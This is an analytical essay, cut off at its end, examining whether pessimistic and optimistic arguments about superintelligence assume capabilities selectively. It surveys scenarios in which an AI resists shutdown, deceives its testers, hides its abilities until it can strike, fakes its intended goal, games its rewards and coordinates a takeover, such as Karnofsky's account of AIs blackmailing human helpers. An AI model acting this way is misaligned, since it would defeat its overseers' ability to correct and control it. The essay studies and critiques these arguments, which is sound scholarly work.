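# Selective assumptions about superintelligence in optimistic and pessimistic arguments

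## What it means to argue from unlimited intelligence

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical artificial intelligence that far surpasses humans at nearly every kind of mental work. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design machines better than itself. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote his view that this would be the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers have tended to focus on either the promise of such a machine or the condition that it be kept under control.

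In this dispute, pessimists hold that a superintelligence could easily, or would by default, be catastrophic for humanity. Optimists hold that an AI's intelligence would itself make it safe or beneficial, so the term doesn't cover people who are hopeful because they expect engineers to make AI safe.

In the pessimist's story, a company builds an AI to make paperclips. The AI becomes more intelligent than its makers and realises they might switch it off. It deceives the people who test it, gets past every defence they have, and turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips, without ever considering whether paperclips are worth having.

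In the optimist's story, a company builds an AI to help with medicine. The AI becomes more intelligent than its makers and finds a cure for every disease. It could also take over the government, but it is intelligent enough to understand why it should not, so it hands over the cures and leaves people in charge.

Critics of both stories say the storyteller gives the AI abilities where the plot needs them and withholds them where they would spoil it. The paperclip maker understands people well enough to fool all of them but never applies that understanding to its own goal. The healer masters biology and also acquires restraint, with no explanation of how. A fair argument would fix the AI's capability level, meaning how much it can do at a stated time, and keep to that level throughout.

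Showing that an argument assumes superintelligence selectively does not by itself refute it. There can be a good reason for an odd mixture of abilities. Chess programs, for example, play better than any human and can do nothing else. Whether the optimistic or the pessimistic argument has such a reason depends on what "intelligence" and "goal" mean in that argument.

### Intelligence and goals

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of that name. Müller and Cannon quote it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". A program that beat everyone at chess would not qualify, but it would come close if it also beat the best doctors, lawyers and negotiators at their own work. Bostrom leaves open how anyone might build a superintelligence and whether it would be conscious.

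A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues as a means. A woman who takes a bus to see her grandson wants the visit for itself and the bus ride only because it gets her there.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the usual form of two claims about how intelligence relates to goals. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. An AI of any intelligence could, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and people disagree about whether the argument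 for danger keeps to that meaning throughout.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. An AI that computes the digits of pi and an AI that makes paperclips could both do more with more computers and energy, so both have a reason to acquire them.

From these two theses, Bostrom concludes only that no one can "blithely assume" that a superintelligence would share the values people associate with wisdom, or that an AI with a harmless-sounding goal would stay out of humanity's way. Neither thesis is a prediction that a superintelligence will be hostile.

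### Predicting a stronger player

No one can predict what a mind smarter than every human would think of, but chess gives us reason to think we can still say something about it. If we couldn't, both the optimistic and pessimistic stories would be pointless.

A person playing a strong chess engine can be confident of losing without knowing which move the engine will make next. The entry *Vinge's Principle* on Arbital, a former reference site for ideas about AI, explains how these fit together. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, would move could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. People who write a program to play better than they do therefore give up predicting its moves, even as they become more confident that it will win. Another entry calls this state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge,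 and rejects outright the idea that we can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, had worked out the underlying reasoning in blog posts. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he considers what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, is a better chess player than another grandmaster, called Mr. G. Yudkowsky plays chess badly, so he would predict the same next move for either man, the one that looked best to him. But he thinks the game is more likely to end in a position where Kasparov has won, and his belief that Kasparov is better consists in that expectation. Similarly, if a friend were driving him to the airport through a city he didn't know, he couldn't predict any of the turns but would still bet on catching his flight.

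Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) turns this into a rough measure that could apply to any agent, including one smarter than us. Take the set $S$ of all possible outcomes and the outcome $s^*$ that the agent actually brings about. Count the outcomes that the agent would rank at least as high as $s^*$, and compare their number with the size of the whole set:

$$\text{optimization power (in bits)} = \log_2 \frac{|S|}{|\{s \in S : s \succeq s^*\}|}$$

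An agent that achieves an outcome in the top millionth of its preference ranking has exerted about 20 bits of optimization, since $2^{20}$ is a little over a million. Calling an agent very intelligent then means expecting the future to end up high in that agent's ranking, by whatever route.

Assuming unlimited intelligence lets pessimists claim that an AI would get past the defences, and optimists claim that it would find the cures, without explaining how. A chess player can likewise predict that an engine will win without explaining how it will do so.

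The pseudonymous writer XiXiDu thought the licence far too generous. *The Futility of Intelligence* proposes taking a sentence in which an AI uses its superior intelligence to gain control within weeks, replacing "intelligence" with "magic", and checking whether the sentence is any less informative. The test also applies to hopeful claims, such as that a friendly AI will use its intelligence to work out what humanity really wants. One reader replied that the word does convey information. Saying that a cheetah won a race because it is fast rules out a head start and lazy rivals, and saying that a general won because he was intelligent rules out larger numbers and better weapons. That seems right, but it helps only if there are already grounds for thinking that this cheetah is fast and that the contest is a race.

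### What the inference needs

The airport example works because the passenger knows that his friend knows the city, wants him to catch the flight, and plans well enough to get him there. Chess meets the same conditions more clearly, with a known goal, a known domain and a record of success. With a superintelligence, we might not know the goal or the domain, and there might be no record of success.

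The formula above cannot be evaluated without the agent's goal, meaning its ranking of outcomes, and pessimists and optimists disagree about what a superintelligence's goal would be. Yudkowsky suggests using some of the evidence to guess what the agent wants and then how capable it is, and testing the two guesses together against what happens next. A reader objected that any behaviour can pass for the successful pursuit of something unless one starts with a fairly narrow idea of what an agent might want. Bostrom lists other approaches. We might know the goal because competent designers put it there, or because the AI began as a copy of a human brain and kept its motives. If neither applies, we can still use instrumental convergence to guess at the means it would seek. This last approach requires the least knowledge but also tells us the least, and Bostrom stresses that it would not tell us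 which actions the agent would take.

A forecast that an AI will succeed assumes that success is possible in the domain where it acts. On a chessboard, the rules determine what can happen. Arbital contrasts this with a *rich domain*, which is too large and irregular for us to search for the best strategies, and whose known workings do not let us rule out particular events. The real world is the extreme example. Even a real game of chess is richer than its rules, as the entry *real is rich* points out, because a player can bribe the opponent, drug him or switch the pieces while he looks away. Pessimists take this as a warning that an AI may have options its guards have never thought of. In another Arbital example, someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house could have followed a plan to run river water over the walls, but would not have understood the plans for an air conditioner.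 Yet the same ignorance also weakens the forecast, because if we do not know everything that is possible, we cannot be sure that what the AI wants is possible.

Mastery of one domain also doesn't carry over to another by itself. DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero already far outplay people, and Müller and Cannon ask why they pose no threat to humanity. They answer that a chess program contains no information about anything beyond its board, and they ask for an explanation of how such a system would ever come to operate beyond the board.

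The remaining basis for predicting that an intelligent agent will succeed is its record. One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* saw nothing mysterious in Yudkowsky's examples, because anyone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on. He added that we have no idea how Kasparov wins, but we know from his past results that he can. Chess computers earned their reputation in the same way, over decades of public contests with definite results. According to *Chess and Informatics*, lecture slides from the University at Buffalo, programs were beating club players in the 1960s. The International Master David Levy bet in 1968 that no computer would defeat him within ten years, and he won the bet in 1978 by 4.5 to 1.5. A program beat a grandmaster in 1988, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997. A short record can mislead.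 A reader commenting on *The Futility of Intelligence* imagined a general who wins four even battles in a row and calls himself a genius, though one in sixteen generals of ordinary ability would do as well by luck. No superintelligence has any record, so arguments about it must extrapolate from weaker systems.

### Could, would and likely

Even if the chess inference is sound, it bears only on what a superintelligence could do. Arguments about superintelligence tend to conflate this with what it would do and how likely a given outcome is. A locksmith could open every front door in the street, but whether he would depends on what he wants. The likelihood of a burglary depends on both his ability and his motives, and on how many such locksmiths live nearby.

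Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* quotes the summary of the case for danger in Bostrom's 2014 book. The first superintelligence "may" have the power to shape the future, it "could easily" have goals unlike any human being's, and it "would likely" have reasons to acquire resources without limit. Bostrom concludes that the outcome "could easily" be rapid extinction. Each of these is a separate claim and needs its own support. If, to use invented numbers, there is an even chance that the AI gets the power, an even chance that its goals are then alien to ours, and a four-in-five chance that it then takes what people need to live, the chance of the whole sequence is one in five. That is frightening, but far too low to say that extinction happens "by default".

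Orthogonality is only a claim about which minds could exist. Bostrom notes that it concerns logical possibility, and that it does not make any particular goal easy to build into an AI. He adds that an AI devoted to calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to make than one with humane values, but that is a claim about likelihood, and orthogonality does not support it.

Optimists make the same shift from "more likely" to "certain". Danaher has some sympathy with the idea that, if there are objective moral truths, a more intelligent being is more likely to discover them and act on them. Under that idea, neither the discovery nor the action is guaranteed. In the medicine story, however, it is certain that the AI will leave people in charge.

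Danaher raises the question of modal standards, which is how probable a scenario must be before anyone may base an argument on it. He suspects that the debate about AI risk has set this standard absurdly low, giving great weight to merely possible events because a superintelligence is supposed to be capable of them. He also allows that with extinction at stake, a 5 or 10 per cent chance may be enough to act on, though an infinitesimal one is not. The probability an argument needs should therefore depend on its conclusion. A pessimist who asks only for precautions needs only a modest probability, provided he states and defends it. A pessimist who predicts catastrophe by default needs a high one, and so does an optimist who proposes to rely on the AI's good sense.

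### Better than humans, or able to do anything

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as far above human beings but sets no upper limit, and a reader can easily mistake "far above us" for "without limit". Danaher compares the reasoning of AI pessimists with that of certain theologians, but notes that God is by definition maximally intelligent and powerful, while a superintelligence is neither.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, acknowledges that a perfect player of tic-tac-toe can only draw against a competent child, because the game leaves no room for further skill. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar argument about chess. AlphaZero's strength is about 3,500 on the Elo rating scale and a pawn is worth roughly 200 points, so without its queen the program should play at about 1,500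 and lose reliably to a grandmaster rated 2,500. The estimate is calculated rather than taken from match results, and it extrapolates from the value of a single pawn to that of a queen. A pessimist can fairly add that outside the rules of chess, a player who is a queen down could still bribe the opponent. But in general, a large enough handicap can cancel a large advantage in skill.

Knowledge is another constraint. *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, an essay in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, complains of the "God-like magical powers" that people grant to superintelligences, among them the power to cure cancer without doing any experiments. If the data that would settle a question do not exist, thinking harder will not produce them. (Physics and mathematics impose limits of their own.)

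These constraints affect the two opening stories differently. To get past human defences, an AI only needs to be better than the defenders at that particular contest, and a superintelligence is close to that by definition. It is unclear whether this would overcome the defenders' starting advantage, since they control the buildings, the money and the power switch. Curing a disease takes more than being cleverer than humans. An AI could surpass every living oncologist and still have to wait years for the results of a trial.

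## The pessimists' case that great capability can serve any goal

The case for catastrophe has three premises. One is that the first superintelligence could gain enough power to decide what happens to everyone else. Another is that its final goal need not include anything people care about. The third is that most final goals would give it reasons to gather resources and stop anyone who interfered. If all three are true, a superintelligence could wipe out humanity without any ill will, as a farmer ploughing a field kills the mice in it.

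Bostrom supports the first premise by arguing that the first system to become superintelligent might gain a decisive advantage, and could then shape the future as it preferred. He calls an agent with no serious rivals a *singleton*, because it could settle policy for the whole world alone. His 2014 book describes how an AI might reach that position, and Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* summarises the abilities it would use. The AI would research better AI until the resulting system could break into software all over the world, manipulate people, make a fortune, design cheap weapons that could overpower armies, and plan so well that nobody noticed in time.

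For the second premise, the orthogonality thesis shows only that a superintelligence with a worthless goal is possible. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares need more than that for the argument of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. When the host of the Clearer Thinking podcast asked Soares whether superhuman AI would kill us all, he said yes, if people build it with anything like today's methods and understanding of AI. MIRI's *The problem* (2025) adds that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us. MIRI also expects a superintelligence to pursue goals rather than just answer questions, partly because AI companies are trying to build systems that do, and partly because solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal.

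The third premise is instrumental convergence, which Bostrom applies even to goals more limited than making as many paperclips as possible. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to recheck the count. An AI that cared only about one small region of space could still use the rest of the universe for defences and for computers to work out how best to arrange that region. Each AI would have a reason to stay in existence, even if it didn't value survival for its own sake, and usually a reason to keep its goal unchanged. People would matter to either AI as possible threats and as physical material. It might cooperate with them for as long as this served its goal, which is the starting point of Bostrom's later scenario of a treacherous turn.

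Bostrom and MIRI draw conclusions of very different strength from these premises. Bostrom says only that extinction could easily follow, but MIRI's research leaders put its probability at more than 90 per cent unless governments step in soon and aggressively. A probability of 90 per cent would require the three premises to average about 97 per cent each.

### Why pessimists leave the plan unspecified

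Pessimists rarely say exactly how an AI would defeat humanity, and they think they don't have to. They argue that we can expect the AI to win without knowing how, just as we can expect a much stronger chess player to win without knowing which moves they will make. Bostrom adds that a superintelligence might use physical effects we haven't discovered.

MIRI adds that not knowing what a superintelligence would do is no reason to think good outcomes are as likely as bad ones, because most of the states of the world it might aim for are incompatible with human life. Someone who drops a watch down the stairs can't say which part will break, but shouldn't think it as likely as not that the watch will run better. This reasoning is only about what the AI would aim for. To argue that it would succeed, the pessimists have to rely on its superiority over its opponents.

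They deny that this superiority amounts to omnipotence. According to *Resources for Chapter 6*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the chapter "We'd Lose" addresses the objection that the book imagines impossible technology, since even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics. The pessimists' case requires only that the AI overcome the opposition people could actually put up. Their case also doesn't depend on any single invention. Bostrom mentions machines that build things molecule by molecule, but adds that some better alternative would also do.

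The AI could also choose when to fight. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* warns that a superintelligent adversary would hide its abilities and make itself indispensable or undetectable until it could strike decisively. This is a good answer to anyone who imagines an AI declaring war while an army could still easily defeat it. But it assumes that the AI can stay hidden until it is strong enough, and how long that takes depends on how quickly its abilities grow. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that *The problem* assumes a very fast rise to superintelligence without saying so, and therefore leaves out steps that the argument needs. Lawfare's review of the book likewise says that Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed.

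Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, raises a deeper objection to the first premise. She doubts that humans owe their power to individual intelligence at all. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, because he lives among people who have shared and stored their discoveries for thousands of years. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century. So we shouldn't expect an AI that is somewhat smarter than one person to produce better weapons than a whole society can. But Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating. Her objection therefore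 applies to a lone AI a little above human level, and much less to many AIs working together.

### The version without superintelligence

Karnofsky's essay is about such a group. He thinks the danger would remain even if no AI ever became much smarter than a person.

He imagines a company that builds one AI able to do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that if the system arrives in about 2036, the computers used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could research how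 to run more copies on the same machines, so their number might soon reach billions.

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky then supposes that, for some reason, these systems coordinate to overthrow humanity. The AIs would first need servers that people could not switch off. They might persuade, pay or blackmail human allies to rent property for them, or secretly use a company's computers while making them appear to do their normal work. Until they were ready, they would mostly behave well, like a population that avoids hopeless local uprisings and waits for a revolution it can win. Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about them whether or not they had bodies.

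One reply is that many companies and governments would have their own AIs, which would keep one another in check. Karnofsky says this doesn't help if the AIs side with each other against us, because the total strength of AIs would then matter against the total strength of humans. That is true, but he assumes that they will side with each other. If half of them sided with humans, neither side would have an advantage in numbers.

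### Which abilities each version grants

Bostrom assumes that his AI has a superhuman ability to predict, plan and find means to its ends, and that it has a lead over any rival. He doesn't deny that it would understand human beings, as it would need to do to manipulate them. He leaves open whether it would grasp moral truths, if there are any, because he thinks an agent could plan superbly either way. He doesn't assume that any of this ability would improve its final goal.

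Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI with the same abilities and enough self-control to hide them. They accept that physics limits what it can do, and they treat its particular plan as irrelevant. The important limit they assume is on its makers, who in their view do not understand AI well enough to choose what it will want.

Karnofsky assumes AIs that are about as skilled as a highly paid scientist, engineer or trader, rather than superintelligent, and that have no bodies. He also assumes that they exist in enormous numbers and coordinate almost perfectly, and he leaves their motives for later essays. That coordination is a large assumption, since no human population of that size has ever achieved it. Copies of a single system might coordinate more easily than people do, because they would start with the same goal. But sharing a goal can also make them rivals, as it would if each copy's goal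 was to win the same chess tournament.

Karnofsky's argument, even if it succeeds, shows only that AIs could defeat us. To show that they would try, pessimists must also argue that having a goal would lead an AI to seek power.

### From finding power useful to seizing it

Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence already contains that step. It states that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

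1. *Goal realization*: some things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals more likely to be achieved.
2. *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The case for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but Thorstad thinks its defenders have mostly supported the first. Very few people who want money also want to rule the world. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

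A pessimist can answer that Thorstad's scruples are among his final goals. An AI that cared only about the digits of pi would have no other goal to weigh against getting the bank's money. This answer works for an AI with a single goal that it can never fully satisfy. But it doesn't show that real AIs will be like that, and an AI with many goals, some of them decent, might behave much more like Thorstad.

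Grace questions whether real AIs would pursue their goals so thoroughly. A machine can tend to bring something about without taking every opportunity to do so. She imagines a household robot that keeps the house tidy by following a vast number of simple rules, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. Nothing in it would lead it to buy steel mills to keep the house tidy. Goals can also be short-term. Someone who wants above all to win the timed chess game he is playing has no reason to start saving for better chess lessons. MIRI's claim about long-term problem-solving is the natural reply, and it has some force, since a system that could carry a research project through years of setbacks would have to keep returning to its aim. But such a system might still ignore most of the ways in which the rest of the world could serve the project.

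### Is the desire for power true by definition?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow raised a different problem in 2024. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without giving anything up, then power is useful to everyone by definition, and we learn nothing about AI from that. Gallow accepts that some means are convergent but does not think power-seeking is one of them.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, quotes this objection and tries to give the claim some content. He describes a situation $t$ by the set $\mathcal{L}(t)$ of *lotteries* an agent could bring about from there, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible final outcome. One situation gives an agent more power than another if it offers every lottery that the other does and at least one more:

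$$t_1 \succ t_2 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \mathcal{L}(t_2) \subset \mathcal{L}(t_1)$$

Tarsney then considers an agent whose goals we know nothing about. It ranks outcomes by a randomly chosen utility function and picks the option with the highest expected utility. The random choice favours no outcome over another and rules out no set of preferences except indifference to everything. He proves that such an agent is more likely to choose $t_1$ than $t_2$. It could do anything in $t_1$ that it could do in $t_2$, and for some goals the extra lotteries in $t_1$ are better.

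A stronger result holds when $t_1$ extends the agent's options in every direction, so that for any lottery it could achieve in $t_2$, it could achieve one in $t_1$ that gives slightly more probability to an outcome it prefers. The agent then chooses $t_1$ with probability 1. Survival usually fits this description, because a dead agent has only the lottery that follows from doing nothing, and a living agent could also do nothing.

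Tarsney replies to Gallow that these results, though elementary, have consequences for behaviour. In the stronger case, the agent would accept a small enough risk of an outcome it disliked in order to get the more powerful position, so the result is not just a matter of how "power" is defined.

But Tarsney also finds a serious limit to his own results. Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so neither of the situations being compared contains all the lotteries of the other. He proves that we can't rank all possible situations, by power or anything else, in a way that predicts which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to prefer. The kind of power an agent prefers can depend on its goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two kinds of power. The first lets an agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it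 raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with any outcome but one prefers the first kind, because it is then certain to be satisfied instead of having a 5/6 chance. An agent that is happy with only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3.

Pessimists can reply with another of Tarsney's points. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no agent, whatever its goals, could expect to do better in any other situation. Nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. If an AI had a good chance of getting such power, we could expect it to be tempted even if we didn't know its goals, unless it already had very good prospects or would have to give up a great deal to try. Tarsney thinks we might learn relatively little from instrumental convergence in a world of many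 strong agents, where none can hope for nearly absolute power and trying to seize power is risky.

This helps Bostrom more than Karnofsky. Bostrom's first superintelligence has a chance at near-absolute power, so his premise about its advantage also supports his premise about its motives. He says that competition from agents of similar strength would complicate the reasons for acquiring resources, in ways nobody fully understands. One of Karnofsky's human-level AIs could not expect to rule anything alone, so it would be similarly tempted only if it could already count on the others to join in and share its aims.

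It is also unclear whether an agent that wanted power for itself would want to take it from us. Thorstad reports Gallow's further argument that disempowering humans might reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to deal with. Tarsney allows that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If friends ordering a pizza would all happily go along with whatever anyone else suggested, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. But he thinks that when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one can gain power only if another loses some. A pessimist would say that people and a paperclip-making AI are in that position.

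### Counting the dangerous goals

MIRI's remark that most possible goals would be bad for us is a claim about the proportion of goals, and so is the best-known mathematical result on power-seeking, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Their agent moves among states, each with a reward. In one example it can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right with slightly more options, or shut down and stay in a single state for ever. Turner and colleagues shuffled the rewards among the states in every possible way and showed that under most arrangements, entering a room is better for the agent than shutting down. They concluded that agents of this kind would tend to resist being switched off, and conjectured that they would also gather resources at the expense of others.

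Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most arrangements of the rewards favour going there. Either we have found an absurdly easy way to make AI safe, or an intelligent agent would see that all these states are much the same and wouldn't care how many there were. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer, as a pessimist surely would. But then the number of states wasn't good evidence about shutdown either. Tarsney's basic result avoids this problem because it compares situations in which one set of options contains the other, which requires no counting.

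Thorstad also objects that the number of possible bad goals is weak evidence of how likely an agent is to have one. For example, he would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He could also blackmail or murder her, so most ways of reordering his preferences would make him a criminal, but adding crimes to the list doesn't make it any more of an accident that he isn't one. He didn't get his values at random from his upbringing, and an AI might not get its values at random from training.

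The pessimists answer that training is a poor substitute for an upbringing, and it has already gone wrong in some cases. One AI, which was rewarded when few tomatoes looked dry, learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another learned to open chests with keys, but in a place full of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts these examples but points out that they involve very simple systems and fall far short of a wish to disempower humanity. Grace notes that a child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose, but an AI that has learned from many photographs almost never does, and she suggests that it might learn human values about as well as it learns faces. She allows one important exception, an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to have the goal its makers intended, while its real goal could be almost anything.

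### Would a superintelligence misunderstand its instructions?

Thorstad makes his most direct charge of selective assumption about a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given tumours to every living person, because that is the fastest way to test treatments. Thorstad says we can't just assume that a superintelligence would have such a "primitive understanding of morality" or of human instructions, when language models already do better. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It proposed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused, explaining that its aim was to save lives and relieve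 suffering.

This is a strong objection to Russell's story. An AI that can master all of medicine in a few hours should be able to work out that people who want a cure for cancer don't want to be given cancer.

But most pessimists would say that the AI they have in mind understands the request and has different goals. Bostrom warns against letting debates about whether an agent is fully rational or moral distract us from the possibility that it is very powerful without being either. On this view, GPT-4o's answer shows that it knows which reply is decent, but an AI with bad goals would know that too, just as a con man knows what honest people expect. Thorstad himself observes that a system aiming to disempower humanity would not help itself by telling us.

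A pessimist who makes this reply can no longer use the literal-minded machine as evidence. He has to explain why training would produce a system that knows what people want but doesn't care, and why its indifference would go far enough to be catastrophic. Soares's answer on the podcast, which referred to modern methods and present understanding, depended on a claim about how engineers build AI today. Neither orthogonality nor instrumental convergence can establish that claim.

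## The optimists' case that greater intelligence brings understanding and restraint

Most pessimists accept that a superintelligence would understand its instructions. Optimists think this is a major concession, because an AI that knows what people want seems close to safe. Some add that it would have no wish to dominate us, or would be wise enough to prefer cooperation. Others think it would discover what is morally right and do it.

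Understanding, restraint and moral insight are separate traits, but optimists often appeal to them together, as if all three were part of intelligence. An AI could understand humans without sparing them, or spare them without caring about morality. Each appeal also depends on an assumption about what the AI would want, which optimists seldom state.

### A machine too clever to misunderstand

In 2012 the AI researcher Richard Loosemore published *The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence*, an essay about stories in which people tell an AI to maximise human pleasure and it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. Loosemore argued that a machine so confused about pleasure would be confused about most other things, including how to use a weapon, and so would never become powerful enough to threaten anyone.

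The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar objection in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), where he treats the ability to work out what a speaker intends as part of intelligence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also complains that stories like Bostrom's assume a machine could be superintelligent without basic common sense.

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, objects that pessimists describe superintelligence inconsistently. Luke Muehlhauser, writing for MIRI, had suggested that a superintelligence programmed to maximise happiness might rewire people's brains so that they were happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore says we would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, so it is odd to call a machine that proposes it superintelligent. He adds that the same AI is supposed to be too clever for anyone to stop, yet it thinks benevolence could mean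 violently overriding people's wishes.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard made much the same complaint about Yudkowsky in 2006. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that learns to value smiling faces and eventually fills the galaxy with microscopic smileys. Hibbard objected that this AI would be intelligent enough to control a galaxy but unable to distinguish a smiley from a human face.

Yudkowsky answered that intelligence would not lead an AI to correct the part of its program that sets its goal. Suppose programmers train a neural network on a million pictures, some labelled as happiness and some not. If none of them shows a microscopic smiley face, nothing in the training guarantees that the network will classify one as the programmers would. The AI might later understand exactly what the programmers meant, but it would still pursue whatever the network classifies as happiness. Yudkowsky said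 that expecting otherwise means imagining a ghost in the machine that reads the code and kindly reinterprets it.

Loosemore replied that this would take only some extra code to compare the AI's goal with what the programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had called such a check a very good idea, but he feared that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore found this baffling, since an AI that has to ask before it acts would have to ask before rewiring anyone. He is right about an AI with that rule, but Yudkowsky was describing one told to maximise satisfaction, and he worried that programmers could easily write the wrong rule.

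### Does a dangerous AI have to think itself infallible?

Loosemore thinks the pessimists' scenarios look plausible only because they assume a particular kind of AI, one that stores its knowledge as explicit statements, has a goal written in the same form, and chooses whatever scores highest by that goal. To carry on with the dopamine plan while its makers protested, this AI would have to treat its own conclusions as beyond question, which Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".

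A capable AI would know that its reasoning is fallible. Many of its concepts would have unclear boundaries, its probabilities could be wrong, and it would often have to stop reasoning before it had considered everything. If its programmers said that the dopamine plan resulted from a design error, it would have good reason to believe them. Loosemore says the scenario makes sense only if the AI then replies, "I don't care."

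He prefers a design in which many weak constraints act at once and the system settles on whatever satisfies most of them, so that no single goal can override everything else. He thinks human minds work this way. By that account, the design had about seven billion working examples in 2014, while there were none of a human-level logical AI. He also predicts that a logical AI would notice the contradiction in its design and rebuild itself using the safer one.

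*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a forum post written in reply, agrees that the doctrine is crazy but denies that Yudkowsky believes it. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI notices the protests and revises its beliefs about what people want, but it carries on because the protests don't change its goal.

### Knowing and caring

Pessimists expect the AI to say "I don't care", the reply that Loosemore offered as an absurdity. An agent can learn from evidence that its beliefs about the world are wrong, but being told that other people have different aims doesn't show it that its own are mistaken. Many people who use contraception know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but they don't conclude that having sex without trying to conceive is a mistake.

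Pessimists also argue that programmers have to give an AI its first goal while it is still too simple to understand what they mean. By the time it understands, it usually has a reason to keep that goal. It could then explain exactly how they should have programmed it, but it would have no reason to let them try again.

Loosemore later said that his critics had changed the subject. He was attacking scenarios in which the AI sincerely wanted to make people happy and checking with them was part of that goal, so it would want to check as much as it wanted anything else. This seems right, and it is a fair objection to anyone who tells the dopamine story as a case of good intentions gone wrong. But a pessimist can drop that version and say that the AI never had the intended goal, only one that led to the same behaviour while it was weak. Loosemore's argument therefore assumes that the programmers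 have already made the AI want to do what they mean, which is what pessimists worry will be difficult.

### Systems that learn from human instructions

The timing argument is strongest when someone writes an AI's goal by hand, and it loses much of its force with language models. Developers first train a language model to predict huge amounts of human writing, from which it learns a good deal about what people mean. They then train it to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers people prefer. They don't need to define "helpful" in code, because the model already has something like the concept when they start rewarding helpful answers.

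Training doesn't remove the distinction between knowing what people want and caring about it, because it rewards a model for what it does, and different motives can lead to the same behaviour. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) apply this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to adjust the model. They say it produces compliance with human preferences and not an intrinsic concern for human welfare. Behaviour alone can't establish this, since good behaviour doesn't prove either that a model cares or that it doesn't. For an AI trained in this way, the pessimists' reply therefore shows only that it might not care about what we want, even though it understands us.

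### Does taking over require common sense?

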